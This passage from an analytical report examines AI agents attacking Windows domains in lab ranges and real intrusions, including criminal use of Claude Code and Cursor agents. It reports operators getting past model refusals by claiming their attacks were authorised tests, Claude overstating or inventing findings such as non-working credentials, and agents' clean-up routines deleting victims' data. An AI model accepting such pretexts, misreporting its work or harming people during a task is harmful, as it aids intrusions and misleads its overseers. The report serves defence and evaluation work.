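The military results also provide less evidence about Active Directory than they first seem to, because the attackers started outside the network and mostly got no further than the mail servers and other machines that face the internet. One tried more than 80,000 passwords. Another found a working login, but a firewall blocked its use. These were failures to break in, so they don't show how the agents would have done from the foothold that an assumed-breach test provides.

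Detection was a poor predictor of the outcome. On the enterprise range, the defender noticed the attack in seven of ten experiments and still lost machines in all of them. Its fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that experiment still took all 12 machines. In another experiment, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. The attacking agents used none of the usual methods of concealment, so a more careful intruder might be harder to detect.

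The defenders also made damaging mistakes. One hardening script left a readable password on a workstation, where the attacker found it. In other experiments, defenders locked themselves out of the machines they were protecting. Human administrators make such mistakes too, but an agent with administrator rights can make them on every machine within minutes.

Opus 4.6 is much weaker than the current models, and it had less time than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that good passwords and segmentation stop an older agent at the edge of a network, but weak evidence that they would stop a current one.

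### What "hardened" meant in two assessments

In a September 2026 assessment, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to conflict with the result on Zero Energy. Within three months, the AI Security Institute reported that the same model had taken over the Institute's hardest range in every completed run.

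In Irregular's tests on current commercial products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a mobile device. But neither model solved any challenge in Elite, the top difficulty class.

Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but judging by one of its examples, the term probably means a product with all of its protections on. In that example, GPT-6 Astra broke into the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. The test had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines that code, and the model would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Zero Energy was hardened in a different sense.

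| | Irregular's hardest targets | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| What the model attacked | Individual products and devices | A small network with three forests |
| Protections | Probably all of the product's own | Strong network controls, but no Credential Guard |
| Updates | Current versions | Nothing from September 2026 or later |
| Possible routes | Flaws in one product | Flaws in any machine, or in how machines trust each other |
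| GPT-6 Astra's result | No Elite challenge solved | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The most important difference between attacking a network and attacking a single target is probably the number of possible routes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a usable weakness in any one component. In a network of 20 independent components, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real advantage is smaller because taking a domain usually requires several weaknesses in the right order, but an attacker on a network can still avoid the best-protected parts, which isn't possible with a single target.

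The router error and the missing updates in Zero Energy also made some of its agents' successes easier. Time may have mattered too, since GPT-6 Astra's median run there took 42.6 hours. Both results can therefore be right. GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network without being able to break the most hardened product in it.

The Elite label is evidently only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones but only 30% of the Medium ones.

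Irregular also ran a separate set of short tasks, 22 in total, that bears more directly on defended networks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% at evading defences, against 51% for the older model. This is a narrow test, but the newer model had improved at attacking without improving measurably at evading defences. A range with no defenders tests only the ability to attack.

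### Whether real domains are easier or harder

Real domains probably offer more attack paths than Zero Energy did, because old accounts and forgotten permissions build up over the years. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests an automated defence on two live Active Directory ranges, describes the ESC1 certificate flaw as widespread in real companies.

Even a security-conscious organisation can have such flaws. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Its staff directed the search and knew the system, so this was not an attack. But it suggests that models can find mistakes nobody planted.

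The size of a real network alone doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system, examined a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. But finding flaws across a large network is easier than taking control of its domain, and a large network has more machines that can raise an alarm.

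Cloud identity could make a takeover harder or easier. If a cloud provider checks an employee's login and asks for a second proof of identity, control of the local domain may not be enough to get in. But many companies sync accounts and passwords between the local domain and the cloud, and attackers can use that connection. GOAD and Zero Energy have no cloud services, so results from them can't show which effect is larger.

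Monitoring is the strongest reason to expect real domains to be harder to attack, but a lab can overstate how well it works. Almost every odd login in a lab belongs to the attacker because there are no real employees. In a company, odd activity also comes from people forgetting passwords, administrators working late and old programs behaving strangely. *BlueSTAR* adds that defenders of real networks work from incomplete and ambiguous observations and their countermeasures do not always take effect.

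An agent would probably find a path through a typical company's domain more easily than through Zero Energy. Whether it could finish the attack depends on how soon someone acts on an alert, and that varies widely between a bank with a night shift and a small manufacturer with two administrators.

### What a defended test would have to measure

The most useful measurement is whether the defender can detect and contain the attack before the agent gains domain control. On the military range, detection and containment took 48 minutes together. The fastest enterprise takeover in the June study took 84 minutes, and the fastest run in Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes. A 48-minute response would have finished before either of them, provided that it worked. A test should therefore record the times to detection, containment and domain control, and whether the agent got back in after containment.

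A test against a defended network should count control of the domain separately from the number of machines compromised. Losing two firewalls is very different from losing a domain controller, and the June study shows how a broad definition of compromise can hide that difference.

A defence also has to leave the network usable. In another experiment, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had defending agents protect a network of 30 machines outside the two main ranges. The attacker's score fell from 20 of 30 targets to none because the defenders' firewall rules had made every server unreachable, which would be an outage in a real company. *COHORT* (2026) describes a better method, which repeats the attack after each fix and then checks that ordinary connections still work. Simulated employees would also help, since they would complain about locked accounts and generate the false alarms that defenders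 have to sort through.

Testers should collect records of the defence's actions from both the attacker and the defending side. Defender's records omitted two of the 15 interventions that NodeZero detected, and an agent's own account of its success can be wrong, which is why Booz Allen scores attacks from network and domain logs. Testers should also leave alerts in place until an attack ends, then reset them before the next one. Resetting them during an attack switches off part of the defence, and failing to reset them between attacks lets one attack influence the result of another.

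Each defended run needs an undefended one with the same model, foothold and time limit. If an agent takes the domain in 90% of undefended runs, about 20 runs of each kind would be enough to detect a fall to 50% roughly four times in five. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, 40 runs would cost about $6,700, although the defenders' wages could easily exceed that. The runs should also cover several differently built domains, because 40 runs in one unusual network could give a precise result that applies only to that network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that a test environment is useful only to the extent that it matches the constraints of the real task.

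## How much human direction real intrusions have needed

In laboratory tests, the newest models have taken over Windows domains without human direction, but real attackers have kept more of the work for themselves. In the intrusions that investigators have described in detail, people apparently chose the victims, and models did varying amounts of the work after that.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

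In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

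Human operators picked the targets. The group's harness then divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a login, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in and the use of stolen credentials inside it, and they decided which data to take. In its shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per target.

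These decisions took little time. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, compared with five to 20 minutes for the person. The model accounted for between 86% and about 99% of the total time in each example, depending on which ends of these ranges are used.

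Such percentages are weak evidence of whether the attack needed the person. An agent that issues 200 commands between two approvals has taken 99% of the actions, but the attack stops if the operator withholds the first approval. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. An agent works so fast that it will dominate any count of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical of the claim.

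Claude's errors are better evidence of a real need for people. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. Dos Santos's harness later caught many such errors automatically, so attackers may now be able to leave this checking to ordinary software.

Anthropic describes the model moving through databases, logging systems and other internal services, but doesn't mention Active Directory. The campaign is an early example of how attackers divide the work, but it isn't evidence about domain control.

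### A script for mapping the directory

A model played a much smaller role in an intrusion of 3 June 2026 that the security company Huntress investigated. According to *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026), the attacker logged in to a Windows machine remotely with stolen credentials and ran a script that a language model had written. The script listed the domain's users, computers, groups and trusts, saved them in spreadsheets and produced a neat summary. The attacker then copied data out with legitimate cloud tools.

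Huntress inferred the model's role from the script. According to its title, the script was now fully fixed, which suggested that somebody had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The attacker had also left in an example server name that the model had apparently supplied. The script had five ways of finding a domain controller, where a human programmer would probably have written one.

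The model wrote the tool, and a person apparently did the rest. BloodHound has collected similar information since 2016, so this case fits the sceptics' view well. Huntress concluded that "AI isn't changing the game". The script may still have mattered to this attacker, who perhaps could not have written it without the model.

Administrators can't stop this kind of mapping completely, because ordinary accounts need to read much of the directory. They can require multi-factor authentication for remote logins, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Huntress warns that antivirus signatures are useless against a previously unseen script and recommends monitoring behaviour instead. Whoever wrote the script, defenders see much the same behaviour when an account suddenly reads every user, computer and group.

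### Agents in Aur0ra's attacks

The best evidence of criminals using agents inside target domains concerns Aur0ra, a ransomware group active since about April 2026. Its operators used Cursor, a coding assistant whose agent can run commands, and investigators recovered records of the operators' requests to it.

Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports findings from the security company Sophos. The attackers broke in and deployed the ransomware themselves, but gave agents logins, targets and objectives for the work in between. The agents mapped the network and Active Directory, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little human input. In some networks the agents gained rights to manage the domain, and the ransomware gang Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its leak site.

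Assumed-breach tests, such as those on GOAD, skip initial access. Aur0ra's operators handled that step themselves, so the tests are more realistic than they might seem.

Another security company, Gambit, studied the group's sessions from 8 April to 21 May, which covered ten target organisations. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) confirms that the agent received credentials or an existing route before it began. OODA Loop reports that Reuters counted at least seven breached companies, and compares the agent to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call.

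The amount of human direction varied by task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* describes some requests in which the operator gave only an objective, such as finding out what rights an account had. In others, the operator specified the tool or told the agent to follow a plan it had produced earlier. The agent did not always reach its objective.

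In one of the instructions that Sophos recovered, the operator told an agent to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and try other routes. The cochise agents that kept guessing a strong password in 2025 had nobody to redirect them. Such a message takes a few seconds to write, so it would barely add to a measure of the human's share of the work, but it can determine whether a run stalls.

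The agents also refused some requests at first. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the operators almost always got past the refusals by insisting that the attack was a test (recounted in *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks*). Anthropic had seen the same deception in 2025. Such a claim is hard for a model to judge because an authorised test and a crime can involve the same commands on the same kind of network. A provider can check who the customer is, but Aur0ra's operators used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot as well as Cursor's own, so stricter checks by one provider might only have led them to switch to another.

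It is harder to establish how far the agents got. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* traces one Russian-speaking affiliate of the operation, who was active against more than 20 organisations between April and July. Four of them later appeared on the leak site. UltraViolet Cyber reports that the affiliate had domain-level access at 17 of the organisations. That count includes any access the affiliate gained by hand, so it is only an upper limit on what the agents achieved.

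These figures can't be added together either. Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed directory of files, so the ten organisations in one report probably overlap with the 20 in the other.

UltraViolet Cyber advises defenders to check their certificate templates first. The unaided Claude models in dos Santos's tests never tried to attack certificate services. If Aur0ra's agents did, the operators' more specific instructions may have been the reason.

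### Joining the domains of a group of schools

A ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 seems to have involved a closer mixture of human and model. The attacker was an affiliate of a group called 3AM. Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, could not determine how the attacker got in. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro*, gives the sequence:

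1. On 10 September the attacker took credentials stored in the schools' backup system.
2. Over the next three days the attacker used stolen administrator credentials to try to run commands on other machines.
3. On 14 September the attacker created two new domain administrator accounts as a way back in, and copied about 40 financial files.
4. On 19 September the attacker connected three separate Active Directory domains with two-way trusts, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them.

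The evidence that a language model was involved comes mostly from how quickly the attacker retried failed commands. The next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds after a failure, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu concludes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

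Baciu notes that Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. A delay of 40 seconds is long enough for someone to do that. The timing is therefore reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that it ran them in a loop on its own.

The trusts are the most interesting part for Active Directory because they let the attacker use one of the new accounts across all the schools. Setting up a trust is fussy, since both sides have to match and one wrong detail stops it from working. Baciu suggests this work suits a model, which can read each error and try again.

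However, the attacker already had domain administrator accounts by then. For the part of the attack that agents find difficult in tests, the attacker had used stolen administrator credentials, some of them from the backup system. The model apparently helped the attacker extend control of the domain, not gain it.

Defenders had several chances to notice the attack. New trusts and new domain administrators are both rare, so an organisation can set an alert for every one. Bitdefender recommends treating the backup system as a target, keeping each domain's administrators separate, and never storing powerful credentials for several domains in one place. The last step matters most for the trusts, because an attacker normally needs administrative rights in both domains to create one.

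### Unit 42's campaigns

In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described more ambitious uses of agents in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Attackers used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to breach organisations autonomously, but people still launched the attacks. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or retrieved data at ten.

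"Autonomous" here describes how the agents broke in, not who decided to attack. Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target, so the ten organisations do not imply a success rate of ten in 25.

Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across several platforms using standard tools. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, September 2026) describes an earlier case in which an attacker with autonomous agents breached a company's network within hours.

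None of these summaries links an agent's success to Active Directory. The campaigns Unit 42 reported are therefore evidence that attackers now trust agents with live intrusions, but they don't establish how much human help an agent needs to take over a domain.

### Who did what

The four cases with enough detail to compare divide the work as follows.

| Case | Entry | Choice of target | Movement inside the network | Final action |
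|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Model, after a person approved | People | Model, after a person approved the use of credentials | Model collected data, and people approved what to take |
| Huntress case, June 2026 | Person with stolen credentials | Apparently a person | Apparently a person, using a map from the model's script | Apparently a person, using cloud tools |
| Aur0ra, 2026 | People | People | Agents, with some human direction | People deployed the ransomware |
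| 3AM, September 2026 | Unknown | Probably a person | Probably a person choosing tasks and a model retrying commands | Encryption of 37 machines, with the roles unclear |

The model might have been able to do a job even where a row shows a person doing it. Attackers have no obvious reason to hand over the choice of victim, since it takes little effort and depends on what they want. A gang also has good reason to control when it deploys ransomware, because doing so reveals the attack and starts a negotiation.

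Attacks outside Windows domains suggest that an agent can carry out the last step. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, July 2026) describes JadePuffer, an attack that the security company Sysdig attributes to an agent with no human directing it. The agent encrypted the configuration records of a server application. When a login the agent had created failed, it found and fixed the cause in about 31 seconds, according to Trend Micro.

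Another attacker ran agents against online retailers almost unattended. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, counts 105 attack projects and at least 27 compromised companies in six days in September. In some breaches, the agents' clean-up routines deleted data or disrupted the business. A ransomware gang would have a reason to avoid deleting data, since a victim is unlikely to pay for data that no longer exists.

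The agents may have needed human direction to move inside the network. Aur0ra's operators corrected their agents and sometimes told them which tool to use, and the espionage group had to check Claude's claims. These interventions addressed the same weaknesses that stalled agents in the laboratory, so at least some of the attacks would probably have failed without them.

But Gambit's logs from April and May show the criminals using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, when better ones were available. By the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had taken all three GOAD domains with no person directing it. The Aur0ra sessions show how much help criminals gave an older model in the spring, and a group with something like GPT-6.2 Astra might need to give less.

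### What investigators can and cannot see

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on its source. Aur0ra's records include the operators' instructions, so investigators could see who proposed a step. Anthropic could see the espionage group's exchanges with Claude, but not what the operators did with other tools. Huntress and Bitdefender had only the traces on their customers' machines and had to infer the rest.

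Such inferences can be wrong. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit that explored Active Directory, chose follow-up actions and reassessed as results came in. It behaved much like an agent but selected from predefined workflows. NodeZero's scripts do something similar on GOAD, so an investigator who saw only fast, adaptive behaviour in the logs could easily mistake a script for a language model.

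Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and miss a model's involvement. A model that uses ordinary administrative tools and makes few errors may leave nothing that identifies it. In the Huntress case, investigators noticed the model partly because the attacker carelessly left an example name in the script. A more careful attacker's use of a model might never be reported.

Failed attacks are also mostly missing from public reports. A company that blocks an agent at the edge of its network may not know that the attacker was an agent, and has little reason to publish the event. One exception is a campaign that Unit 42 described in July, in which the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets with a mixture of autonomous and manual methods. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could confirm success against three, or about 0.7%, though the true rate could be higher because some successes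 may have gone unconfirmed. A report that described only the three victims would have made the attacker seem much more capable.

A low success rate matters for judging autonomy, even if it may not trouble an attacker who can easily try hundreds of targets. If an agent succeeds alone in three networks but stalls in hundreds, it still needs either a person's help or many targets.

The published cases also overrepresent attackers who made mistakes. Gambit reconstructed the retail campaign from the attacker's own server, and Aur0ra's affiliate left a directory open to the internet. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the group used Anthropic's model. A group that secured its servers and ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would probably escape all these investigations, and it might use agents differently.

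Nearly all of the investigators sell something that the findings make more attractive. Dekel and Fakterman's article appears beneath a list of 15 Palo Alto Networks products and services. In August, the same company's researchers warned that organisations were unprepared for the next wave of agent attacks (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Anthropic sells the model that the spies misused, and its report recommends using AI for defence.

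This commercial interest doesn't always lead companies to exaggerate. Huntress and Bitdefender both stressed that the attackers used familiar methods, and Sophos concluded that existing controls such as patching and stronger login checks still work if defenders respond quickly. But all three companies also sell protection against familiar methods, so their restraint doesn't prove they are neutral. The most trustworthy details are those that don't help sell anything, such as Baciu's admission that a person might have been pasting the commands.
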